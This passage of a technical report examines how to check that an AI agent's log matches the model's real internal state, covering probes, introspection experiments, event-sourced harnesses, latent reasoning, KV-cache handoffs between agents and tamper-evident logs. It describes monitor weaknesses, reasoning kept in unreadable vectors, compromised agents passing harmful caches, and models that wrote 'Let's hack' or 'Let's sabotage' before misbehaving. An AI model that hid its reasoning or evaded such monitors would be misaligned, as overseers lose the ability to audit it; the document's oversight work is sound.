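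However, matching fingerprints don't prove that the model wrote the text. Someone with the weights could write a response by hand, run the model over it and store the resulting fingerprints, which would pass every check. Ong and colleagues describe a cheaper fraud that would also work, in which a small model writes the response and the large one only runs prefill over it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds that fingerprints of the last layer alone aren't enough to verify the whole computation. Token-DiFR makes both frauds much harder, because each recorded token has to be the one that sampling with the seed would have produced.

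Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Replaying such a response would require a log that records whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement, or an extra token that the large model added after accepting every proposal.

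The biggest obstacle for outsiders is that all these methods need the model's weights. If the model is open, a customer can send prompts at a temperature of zero and replay the answers on their own hardware, but a dishonest provider could use the correct model only for requests at that temperature. *From Models to Services* (2026) explains that customers of a closed model can compare the service's current answers only with its earlier ones. This comparison can show that the service has changed, but not whether the log of a particular response is correct.

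## Asking the model and probing its activations

Customers who can't replay a closed model can still question it during a session. Whoever hosts the model can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations as it runs. Both checks examine the running model instead of the log.

### Planted facts

The simplest test is to prompt the model for a fact that it could get only from its context. Suppose the developer of the museum agent puts "The session code is heron-4417" next to the rules at the start of the conversation, and hours later the software prompts the agent for the code. If the agent gives the code and couldn't have looked it up in a file, the code was still reaching the model, either directly or through something derived from it, such as a summary. A random guess at the four digits alone would be right once in 10,000 attempts on average.

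A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because models sometimes overlook text that is in a long context. Planting several codes at intervals helps. If the model recalls all of them except three neighbouring ones, the part of the conversation that contained those three is probably missing.

A model can also give a fluent wrong answer. It always produces a next token, and attention has no term for missing text, so nothing signals that text is missing. If the agent has lost its rule about showing pages before publishing, it may list rules that such agents usually have when asked about its own. It might name the lost rule by luck, and the developer would conclude that the rule was still in the context. Asking "Do you have to show me pages first?" is worse because the question suggests the rule. A good test is to ask for details that nobody could guess and to include a decoy, such as a second code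 that never existed. If the model supplies a value for the decoy, its other answers deserve less trust.

Asking about a planted fact tests only whether the model still has that fact. A summary may keep an odd-looking code and drop the rule beside it, so codes are better at revealing truncation and clearing, which remove whole stretches of text, than at revealing what a summary left out.

The question should go to a copy of the conversation that the software discards afterwards, so that the test doesn't affect the agent's work. The copy also has to reuse the session's cached entries to reveal a state mismatch. If the server recomputes them from the tokens, the answer is no evidence about the original state. The same problem arises when investigators reopen a logged conversation a week later and ask the model why it acted as it did, because the model then works from a new state computed from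 the log.

### Did the model mean to say that?

There is direct evidence that a model's account of its own words can depend on its internal state as well as the transcript. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1.

Researchers asked the model which word came to mind when it read a certain sentence. They then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically answered that it was an accident.

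Lindsey repeated the test after adding a vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the sentence before the answer. The vector was the difference between the model's activations when asked about bread and its average activations when asked about other things. With this change, Opus 4.1 became more likely to say it had intended the word.

The test covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls:

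- Lindsey also added the vector for an unrelated word, and measured the effect against whichever was lower, the apology rate with that vector or with none.
- Adding the right vector only after the answer, on the tokens of the follow-up question, had no similar effect.
- Lindsey asked the model to copy out the sentence, to check that the change hadn't simply replaced what it read.

Apologies fell most in Opus 4 and 4.1, and by a smaller amount in many of the other models. Lindsey gives the apology rates only in charts.

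The transcript contained the same sentence, word and question with and without the added vector, so a model that judged only from the text would have answered the same way both times, apart from chance. The experiment in effect deliberately created a mismatch between the transcript and the model's internal state, and the model's answer changed with the state.

The answer can still be false. Opus 4.1 had not chosen "bread", yet it accepted the word and invented a reason why it had come to mind. An answer that contradicts the log is a reason to examine the state, but agreement doesn't prove that the state was right.

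In a follow-up, *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested the effect of changing only the KV cache in Llama-3.1-70B, using pairs of prompts such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". When they put the opening words of an answer about haggis after the first prompt, the model correctly reported that someone else had started its answer. They then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's message with those from the haggis prompt. Before the replacement, the probability that the model reported an inserted opening was between 0.56 and 0.99 across the five subject areas they tested. Afterward, it was 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the other four.

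Conversely, a mismatched cache could make the model disown an answer it had given freely. This was possible in all eight areas, though the timing of the replacement mattered. The cache could even be replaced after the model had finished answering, just before it gave its verdict. The prompts were simple and the model is old, so the rates may not carry over to agents with long contexts.

### How far to trust a model's report

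Models are much worse at noticing a change when nobody gives them a reason to look for one. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 was told that a researcher might inject a "thought", and it noticed and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

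Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found an even stronger dependence on wording. They altered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's internal state during a first exchange, stopped, and then asked the model about the change, which it could detect only through its cache. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3 percent with the change and 0.2 percent without it. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the figures rose to 39.9 and 0.8 percent. But a similar document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 percent, so a question that works on one model may not work on another.

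Smaller models may be unable to tell whether their computation has changed. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered case scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Yes-or-no questions have a further problem, because altering a small model's state can push it towards "yes" whatever the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that on Llama-3.1-8B this push was almost identical for questions about the model's state and for factual questions whose answer is "no".

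Even when a model correctly answers "yes", we may learn little about the cause. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often noticed a change but named the wrong concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations weren't altered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought, and couldn't reliably tell the prompt from an injection when offered both explanations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may just be detecting that something is unusual.

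This is a strong objection to using such reports as an alarm, because an odd prompt appears in the log and an altered state doesn't. It is a weaker objection to the "bread" and haggis results, where the answer changed even though the text stayed the same. Those results show that a model's state can affect its report, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model can inspect its state.

### Edited conversation histories

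A harness may also change the model's earlier replies, for example by repairing a tool call. If the log keeps the original reply, the result is an input mismatch. If the log contains the edited version, it matches the input, but the harness's edit is wrongly attributed to the model.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect text inserted in their name. They found harmless questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the opposite answer. When asked whether it had written everything itself, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never misidentified unedited text as inserted. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning.

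Models rarely report edits to their earlier replies unprompted. In a separate test of 14 models that were asked only to continue an edited conversation, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever said that an earlier reply wasn't theirs. Models also often drifted back to their usual answer without reporting an edit, so the log would show an unexplained change of answer.

The cues can be superficial. Opus 4.6 classified most of its own successful coding sessions as not its own. Opus 4.5 based some of its answers on hidden tags that the testing software Inspect had added while reloading another model's messages. The tags were visible only in the raw API requests, so these answers pointed to text missing from an ordinary transcript. But a developer who has stored the model's raw output can find edits far more reliably by comparing that output with the next request.

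### How a probe reads the state

A probe doesn't depend on the model's ability to describe anything. To train one, a developer collects examples with and without some property, runs them through the model, and saves the activations from a chosen layer. For a vector of activations $x$, the simplest probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the others. The model's own weights stay fixed.

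Suppose the activations have only two numbers, and training gives $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. For $x = (1.5, 0.5)$ the sum is 1.5 and $p$ is 0.82. For $x = (0.2, 0.8)$ the sum is −1.4 and $p$ is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first would raise an alarm.

A probe reads activations from the same computation that produces the answer, and that computation reads the KV cache. If the server has deleted the cache entries for a rule or loaded entries computed with another adapter, the activations reflect the fault. The probe can detect this only if it runs live or the server saves the activations. Running it on the log afterwards recomputes the model's state, which may not contain the fault.

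Probes can detect changes that models fail to report. In two of Ferrara's models, a probe detected the altered computation with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the state of one sentence out of nine in OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose training stages are public. Early in training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1 percent. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent. The model's score fell to 37.7 percent when the researchers made the change in a different layer.

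However, these probes were trained on the same kind of artificial change that they later detected, and neither study tested evicted entries or foreign adapters. Rubin and colleagues could also locate the sentence with 37.2 percent accuracy in an untrained network. So a probe can find information in a model's state even if the model doesn't use it.

### Error rates in service

Google uses probes in its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that the best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe first and passing the 8 percent of prompts with the least certain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

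The probes were weaker on long contexts, which matters here because compaction and clearing happen in long conversations. One reason is that averaging scores across all tokens can hide a few high ones. If 10 tokens score 5 and the other 9,990 score −1, the average is −0.994 and the probe detects nothing. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the highest-scoring tokens instead.

Probes can add little computation to running a model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, which takes about 377,000 operations per token. The model needs roughly 54 billion, at two per parameter. In the paper's tests, the probes caused refusals in 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations and resisted known jailbreaks about as well as separately trained classifiers.

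A monitor can have a good overall score and still work poorly as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes one that used activations together with visible features and had an AUROC of 0.957. With a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, it caught only 64.2 percent of the cases. At those rates, in the earlier example of 100,000 daily responses with 300 bad ones, it would catch about 193 of the bad responses and raise nearly 5,000 false alarms. Another monitor, with an AUROC of 0.922, caught none of 38 cases at its 5 percent threshold. In that test, thresholds meant to give 10 percent false alarms gave 18.7 to 20 percent.

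False alarms are more common with agents because the probe checks many responses per task. If it wrongly fires on 0.1 percent of responses, independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-call session is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5 percent. Operators should therefore set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate per session.

### Which mismatches each check could reveal

A probe detects only the property it was trained on, and it can't reconstruct missing text. For the museum agent, a developer could train one on pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the approval rule is present. The examples without the rule would need to include lines such as "User has approved the first three pages", or the probe might learn to detect the word "approved". The developer would have to retest the probe after every change of weights or adapter, since it depends on the activations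 of one model. None of the studies above tested a probe for a lost rule.

| Mismatch | Asking the model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| The harness or provider removed text | Good for planted details, unreliable for common rules | Only for a rule it was trained on |
| The model received text that the log lacks | Possible, but the model may invent text or have orders to keep it secret | Only for a kind of text it was trained on |
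| The server evicted a rule's entries | Possible, if the question reuses the same cache | Possible with training on such cases |
| The state came from another adapter, or a bit flipped | Unlikely to help | Untested in these studies |
| Someone edited the model's earlier replies | Sometimes, when asked directly | Possible with training on such cases |

Asking the model requires no training and no access to its weights. If the session's state is still cached, asking takes little more compute than the short question and answer themselves, so a harness could do it after every compaction or clearing. A probe adds almost no compute per token, but building one takes labelled examples and engineering work, so probes make sense mainly for a few important rules on a busy service.

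Only the host can run a probe. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside vLLM. A probe can run before each new token, which adds delay but allows it to stop the response, or in parallel, which adds no delay but may flag a mismatch too late to prevent an action. If a mismatch could lead to a deletion or a payment, the host should run the probe before each token and accept the delay.

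## Building systems whose state can be recomputed from the log

The checks so far look for mismatches that have already happened. A developer can prevent many of them by building every request only from the log. The server can still cache the model's state for speed, but it should be able to discard that state at any time and recompute it from the logged tokens.

### From events to tokens

In this design, which programmers call event sourcing, the log is a numbered list of events, and software can only add to the end of it. If $E_1, \dots, E_n$ are the events so far, the input for the next response is

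$$x_n = R_v(E_1, \dots, E_n),$$

where $R_v$ is version $v$ of the code that turns events into tokens, including the chat template and the tokenizer. The museum agent's log might look like this:

| Event | Content | Effect on the next input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, tool definitions and settings | Opens the input |
| 2 | User: "Put the 24 spring events on the website." | Adds a message |
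| 3 | User: "Show me each page before you publish it." | Adds a message |
| 4–60 | Drafts, tool calls and tool results | Add messages |
| 61 | Clear the tool results in events 4 to 30 | Puts placeholders in their place |
| 62 | Summary of events 2 to 60, with event 3 pinned | Replaces events 2 to 60 with the summary and event 3 |
| 63 | User: "Carry on." | Adds a message |

The next input consists of event 1, the summary, event 3 and event 63. The older messages are still in the log, so a reader can rebuild the input for an earlier response by applying the same function to the events that came before that response.

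*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon whose state can be recomputed from the log. When someone rewinds an L3M agent, the harness adds an event that removes the later turns from the model's view without deleting them from the log. It also stores each record before sending the request that depends on it, so a crash can't leave the model with a message that never reached the log.

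The function that recomputes state from the log has to give the same result every time. If a harness reads the clock and writes today's date into the system prompt, anyone who rebuilds the request tomorrow gets different tokens. Recording the date as an event and reading it from the log solves this. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes such a rule for a harness called ActiveGraph, whose components may read the clock, draw random numbers or fetch outside data only through logged calls. ActiveGraph does not enforce the rule in advance, but it has a strict mode that reruns the components and stops at the first event that differs from the recorded one.

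ActiveGraph takes the model's responses from the log during this test, so rebuilding its demonstration run, which had 671 events and 103 model calls, doesn't run the model. A successful rebuild shows that the harness would send the same requests again, but provides no evidence about the KV cache. *ESAA* (2026) used a similar test, with hashes, on two coding projects, the larger of which had 86 events.

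Recording events takes little time. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports less than a millisecond to save an event and less than 20 milliseconds to recover from a crash. It is harder to ensure that nothing bypasses the log. L3M adds short, model-dependent notes to each request without storing them, so an exact rebuild also needs those notes and the version of the rendering code. OpenHands keeps some settings, such as when the user has to confirm an action, in a separate file that it rewrites after each change. Whoever maintains the log should check that such changes are also recorded as events.

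| Part of the design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only events | Someone overwrites an earlier message | The harness never records some of the text |
| Deterministic function | Unlogged text gets into a request | The provider changes the request after it arrives |
| Edits and summaries as events | The log presents removed text as current | The summary leaves out a rule |
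| Disposable state | Damaged or foreign cache entries persist | The server recomputes with the wrong weights or settings |

The method in the third row prevents a mismatch between the log and the model's state, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in how that state is changed. If Claude Code had cleared old reasoning through separate logged events, the faulty version would still have removed too much, but the log would have contained a new clearing event on every turn.

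Customers of closed models should therefore clear and compact the context themselves where they can. But on models that tie encrypted reasoning to the messages before it, the agent can lose any reasoning that came after the edited messages, so it may be better to let the provider make the change and log the provider's report of it as an event.

### When to discard the state

If the log determines every token in the context, the server can discard the cached state and run prefill again. This restores evicted cache entries and replaces damaged or foreign ones, even if nobody has noticed them. Rerunning prefill can't repair text the model wrote from a faulty state. That text stays in the context, and if it includes a bad summary, the model will keep working from it.

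An operator using vLLM can force a recomputation by sending a new `cache_salt`, which matches none of the old cache entries. The request also has to bypass any shared store that ignores the salt. A customer of a closed model can wait for the cached prompt to expire and then confirm that the response shows no tokens read from the cache. Anthropic's price list includes cache lifetimes of five minutes and one hour, so waiting is practical before a rare action but not on every turn.

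Recomputing state costs more than reading it from a cache. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a million input tokens cost \$8, or \$0.20 if they come from the cache. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is \$0.80 against \$0.02. Storing the recomputed state for later turns usually costs extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price for input that is also stored on Opus 4.8, and at that rate the conversation would cost \$1.00 on Fable 5.2. Based on the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same conversation would cost \$1.00 as plain input, \$0.10 as cached input and \$1.25 as input that is also stored.

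Suppose that the conversation continues for 100 turns at about this length, starting with a full cache. Leaving out new messages and the model's output, which cost about the same on any schedule, the totals are:

| When the server recomputes the state | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Never | \$2.00 | \$10.00 |
| Before each of two irreversible actions | \$4.00 | \$12.50 |
| Every twentieth turn | \$6.90 | \$15.75 |
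| Every turn | \$80.00 | \$100.00 |

For example, the third figure for Fable 5.2 comes from 5 recomputations at \$1.00 and 95 cached turns at \$0.02. The last row uses the plain input price because no later turn needs the stored state.

The second row counts each recomputation as an additional request. A harness usually can't detect that an action is irreversible until the model proposes it, and by then the model has already read the cached state. The harness should hold the proposed action, discard the cached state, and have the model generate the turn again. If the model then proposes something else, a person should decide how to proceed, although random sampling alone may explain the difference.

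Recomputing before irreversible actions is the best value for most agents. At these prices, it costs less than most people would pay to avoid one wrongly deleted directory. However, a fault can affect many ordinary turns before the agent reaches an irreversible action. Recomputing every twentieth turn limits this, since a fault that appears at a random moment then lasts about ten turns on average. Compaction is also a good time to recompute, because the new context is short. At 5,000 tokens, a full prefill on Fable 5.2 costs four cents.

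The harness needs a list of irreversible actions. L3M already derives one from what each tool can affect. Its agents can take an action freely if the harness can undo it or has limited its reach in advance. Most other actions go to a reviewer.

### Models that reason in vectors

This design works only if the state comes from text. Some models do part of their reasoning in vectors that never become tokens, a technique known as latent reasoning. *Coconut* and *CODI* are two well-known examples. An ordinary model picks a token at each step and reads it in the next. A latent reasoning model skips the choice. As *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) sets out, it computes

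$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $h_t$ is the last-layer vector, and $g$ either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation. The result, $e_{t+1}$, becomes the next input. After a fixed number of these steps, the model goes back to writing tokens.

If such a model is asked the river question, the log contains only the question and the answer, "the Danube". The vectors may have encoded the lengths of the two rivers, but a reader can't look them up there.

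Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, attribute the recent interest in latent reasoning models to the smaller amount of computation needed to run them, and add that they are harder for people to monitor. *CoLT* (2026) reduces computation by training each vector to stand for an equal share of a written chain of reasoning, so six vectors could replace 120 tokens and save 114 steps. Whether the answers stay as good depends on the model and the task.

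A state produced in this way can still be a function of the log. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a model in which the prompt, the weights and the number of latent steps determine the vectors up to rounding. Rounding matters more here than with text, because a vector carries its error into the next step, while small errors in token scores usually don't change which token the model picks. Storing the vectors therefore makes sense, so that a replay can start each step from the recorded vector and compare only the next one. A vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes about 8 kB.

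Another technique, recurrent depth, runs some of a model's layers several times before each token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI uses this technique in Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny this but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If the loop ends before each token and passes nothing else on, the tokens still determine the model's state and the log can match it, although the model can do more reasoning between one written token and the next.

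*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable step. If depth is counted roughly in layers, a 36-layer model has a depth of 36 between tokens. If the model produces six latent vectors before the answer, it passes through its layers seven times and the depth rises to 252.

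### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues argue that long reasoning has to pass through text, and that this text is worth protecting because people can usually understand it. Reading it has already helped researchers catch misbehaviour, including by models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Models that reason in vectors might never need to put such thoughts into words. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider monitorability before adopting a new architecture and, if they release the model, to document the decision in its system card. They do not propose a ban, because a firm commitment to today's form of written reasoning could hinder better safety methods.

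Supporters of latent methods reply that reasoning in text is slow and discards information, because the model must reduce a vector of thousands of numbers to one token at every step. If a latent method produces the same answer at a lower cost, a company that insists on text will spend more than competitors that don't.

The dispute became much less theoretical in 2026. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that people on both sides of the argument about Astra co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes, and better text prediction in the base model, improve what a model can do without written reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing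 perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence on text prediction and asks all leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. Readable reasoning may therefore lose some of its value even if nobody adopts latent vectors.

Redwood Research, a safety research group, wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much their architectures allow latent reasoning or latent communication between copies of a model. These reports would also help people who keep logs, because a transcript doesn't show whether the model used vectors that weren't recorded in it. A lower price per answer is a weak reason to give up written reasoning steps when someone may have to explain the agent's actions.

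### Agents that pass each other their caches

In most multi-agent systems, one agent writes a message and another reads it, but the sender can instead hand over its KV cache. *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains that the receiver then continues as if it had run prefill on the sender's context itself. LatentMAS, a much-studied example, puts the sender's keys and values in front of the receiver's at every layer, which requires both agents to use the same model. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) removes that restriction with a small trained network that converts one model's cache for another. It reports accuracy about 3.1 to 5.4 percent higher than with text messages, at 2.5 times the speed.

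Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested questions whose evidence was spread across several agents. With Qwen3-4B, the coordinating agent gave exactly correct answers to 22 of 65 questions when it received caches and 15 when it received text. The seven-answer difference is suggestive at best, but a score that gives credit for partly correct answers also rose, with stronger statistical support. The caches took about 279 MB per question. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reduces the amount of data by sending the cache of only one layer.

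A better score doesn't prove that the receiver used information from the sender. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver the cache from a different question. The reported gain for LatentMAS over text was 2.8 percent. On standard maths and science tests with Qwen3 models, the swap changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points. On medical questions, setting the whole cache to zero lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have benefited from having some well-formed cache in front of its own, whatever the cache was about.

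The result was very different when the receiver needed facts that only the sender had. Cheng and colleagues invented pairs of names and code words, showed them to the sender, and asked the receiver which of four names went with a given code word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache that lacked the relevant pairs, it was right about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance. With the cache from another question, its answer matched that question's correct label about 64 percent of the time.

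The receiver's transcript would contain the same question in all three cases, so a reader couldn't tell where a correct answer came from or why a wrong one was wrong. The log therefore needs to record the handover as an event, with a reference to the sender's tokens and the rule for joining the caches. *Agent Primitives* (2026), for instance, renumbers the positions so that the receiver's system prompt comes first and the sender's cache follows. If the sender worked only in text, this record is enough to rebuild the receiver's state. LatentMAS also lets agents reason in vectors, which the log would have to include. Rebuilding a converted cache also requires the converter's weights.

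A log-keeper also has to know that the cache arrived unchanged. Brito and Baquero had the sender attach a signed record containing a digest of the cache, the sender's identity, the session, the model and the accompanying text. The receiver accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered in transit. The signature doesn't protect against a compromised sender, which can sign a harmful cache.

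*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) hides a faint pattern in the cache's numbers that only someone with a secret key can check. The check passed all its tests on 1,500 handovers without a false alarm. A compromised agent still has its own key and could mark a bad cache, and checks further along the chain only partly solve this problem. The pattern also changes the state slightly, so anyone who rebuilds the state from the log has to add the same pattern for the rebuilt state to match the original.

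### Caches and learned prefixes as memory

An agent can also use a cache as long-term memory. The simplest way is to save a document's KV cache and load it in a later session, which avoids prefilling the document again. As a rough guide to the possible saving, a cache read at the Fable 5.2 prices above costs one fortieth as much as processing the text again. The later session's log may contain only a reference to the memory. As long as the operator keeps the document's tokens and the cache's provenance, someone can recompute the state, so the saved copy remains disposable.

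The state can no longer be recomputed from the log if the agent keeps adding to the cache from one session to the next and nobody stores the text. The state then depends on every earlier session, and discarding it would erase the agent's memory of those sessions.

A learned prefix is a set of key and value vectors that a training program adjusts directly, until a model that reads them answers questions as if it had read a long document. The prefix can have far fewer positions than the document has tokens. If 2,000 positions replaced 100,000 tokens in Qwen3-8B, the state would shrink from 14.7 GB to about 295 MB. But in general no sequence of tokens would produce those vectors, so running prefill on the document gives a different state. Repeating the training would require the same data, code and random seed, and rounding might still change the result, so it is safer to store the prefix itself.

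*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) counts any model with opaque long-term memory as having high opaque depth, even if its short-term reasoning is in text. That seems right, because such a memory can carry the result of one long computation into the next without either computation appearing in a transcript.

### What a record of vectors is good for

Each of these systems can have a complete record, but the record has to include more than text:

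| System | What to store so that the state can be rebuilt | What stays unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning | The tokens and every vector | The vectors |
| Cache from an agent with the same model | The sender's tokens, any vectors, and the rule for joining the caches | Any vectors |
| Cache converted for another model | The same, and the converter's weights | Any vectors, and what the conversion changed |
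| Saved cache of a document | The document's tokens and the cache's provenance | Nothing, if the text survives |
| Learned prefix | The whole prefix | The whole prefix |

Digests and replays work for stored vectors and prefixes much as they do for tokens, but they don't make the stored numbers readable. A fixed table maps each token's number to a piece of text, but a vector usually matches no entry in that table, and the nearest entry gives only a hint of what the vector contributes to later steps.

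*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* compares latent vectors with those from written reasoning and alters the latent ones to see how the answer changes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that a model that refines a stretch of text in several passes keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warns that later latent models may not. For now, an investigator with every vector from the museum agent could rerun its decision to publish and still be unable to tell whether the vectors contained the approval rule.

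Requiring an agent to send a short written explanation with its cache doesn't ensure that the explanation matches the cache. In Brito and Baquero's tests, a checker that read only such messages missed harmful changes to the caches, because the text could stay plausible while the cache led the receiver to a different answer.

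## Proving the record to people outside the company

The checks so far suit someone who runs the model or trusts the operator. A customer, an auditor or a regulator may be in dispute with the operator, who controls both the model and the log. Suppose the museum buys its agent as a service, the agent publishes 21 pages without approval, and the museum asks for the log. If the operator deletes the line "Show me each page before you publish it" before handing over the log, the edited log will look as complete as the original.

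*From Models to Services* compared 50 defences for AI services. Customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without that provider's help, so they have to ask for them in the contract, or a regulator has to require them. The best evidence most companies can show an auditor today is an ordinary log, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Some companies have no log, and Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, doesn't log model calls by default.

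### Logs that reveal later changes

The cheapest improvement is to make later edits detectable. The operator can link the log's entries in a hash chain like the one in a prefix cache, where each digest also covers the one before it. Anyone who holds the latest digest can recompute the chain and detect a change to any earlier entry. However, checking one entry this way requires all the entries after it, which may belong to other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single digest, the root, remains. With four entries, $e_1$ to $e_4$,

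$$a_i = H(e_i), \quad b_1 = H(a_1, a_2), \quad b_2 = H(a_3, a_4), \quad r = H(b_1, b_2).$$

Suppose that the museum's log has these four entries and that the operator publishes $r$ the same evening:

1. User: "Put the 24 spring events on the website."
2. User: "Show me each page before you publish it."
3. User: "The first three pages are fine."
4. Agent: publishes the other 21 pages.

The table shows what happens if someone later removes the rule from entry 2. The digests are invented and shortened to two characters.

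| Digest | Original log | Edited log |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 3f | 3f |
| $a_2$ | c8 | 0b |
| $a_3$ | 51 | 51 |
| $a_4$ | 9e | 9e |
| $b_1$ | 7a | e5 |
| $b_2$ | d4 | d4 |
| $r$ | 26 | 91 |

To prove that entry 2 is in the published log, the operator gives the museum the entry itself, $a_1$ and $b_2$. The museum computes $a_2$, then $b_1$, then $r$, and compares the result with the published root. It never sees the other three entries. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only 20 digests, or 640 bytes. The operator should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry such as "yes" and confirm the guess from its digest.

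This proves that entry 2 hasn't changed since the operator published the root, but not that the entry was true when the operator wrote it. If the operator had left out the rule before computing $a_2$, the tree would contain a false entry with a valid proof. The tree doesn't detect honest mistakes either. When Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning, a Merkle tree over the harness's history would have preserved text that the model never received.

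An operator could also show different roots to different people or leave out an entry. Publishing the root where everyone can see it prevents the first. A signed receipt with each response helps against the second, because the customer can later use it to demand proof that the entry is in the tree. The customer can also check the entry against their own messages, but not against a hidden system prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating it should expose. That is fair, but a receipt still prevents the operator from changing its account later.

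### Hardware that vouches for the software

Attestation goes further by identifying the software that wrote the entry. Some processors and GPUs can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the machine. A TEE is meant to keep data private and computation correct even when someone else controls the server, according to Georgia Tech's page on *TEE.fail*. The hardware computes a digest of the software it loads and signs that digest with a key that only genuine chips should have.

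Software inside the protected area could bind request, model and log entry together like this:

1. At startup, it creates its own signing key and has the hardware include the public half in the attestation.
2. It loads the weights and any adapter, and computes their digests.
3. It receives the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so nobody outside can swap the text on the way.
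4. It applies the template and tokenizer, runs the model, and signs a record with digests of the request, the tokens, the weights and settings, the output, and the previous log entry.
5. It returns the signed record with the response and adds the same record to the Merkle tree.

The museum can then check the attestation, the signature and the published root in turn. If all three are valid, the entry came from software with a known digest rather than from an employee writing it by hand.

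To know what that software does, the museum still needs someone independent to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to a program with the attested digest. Even then, attestation only shows which program ran, and that program may still have bugs. For example, if the serving program loads another adapter's cache entries by mistake, it will sign the correct tokens along with an answer computed from the wrong state.

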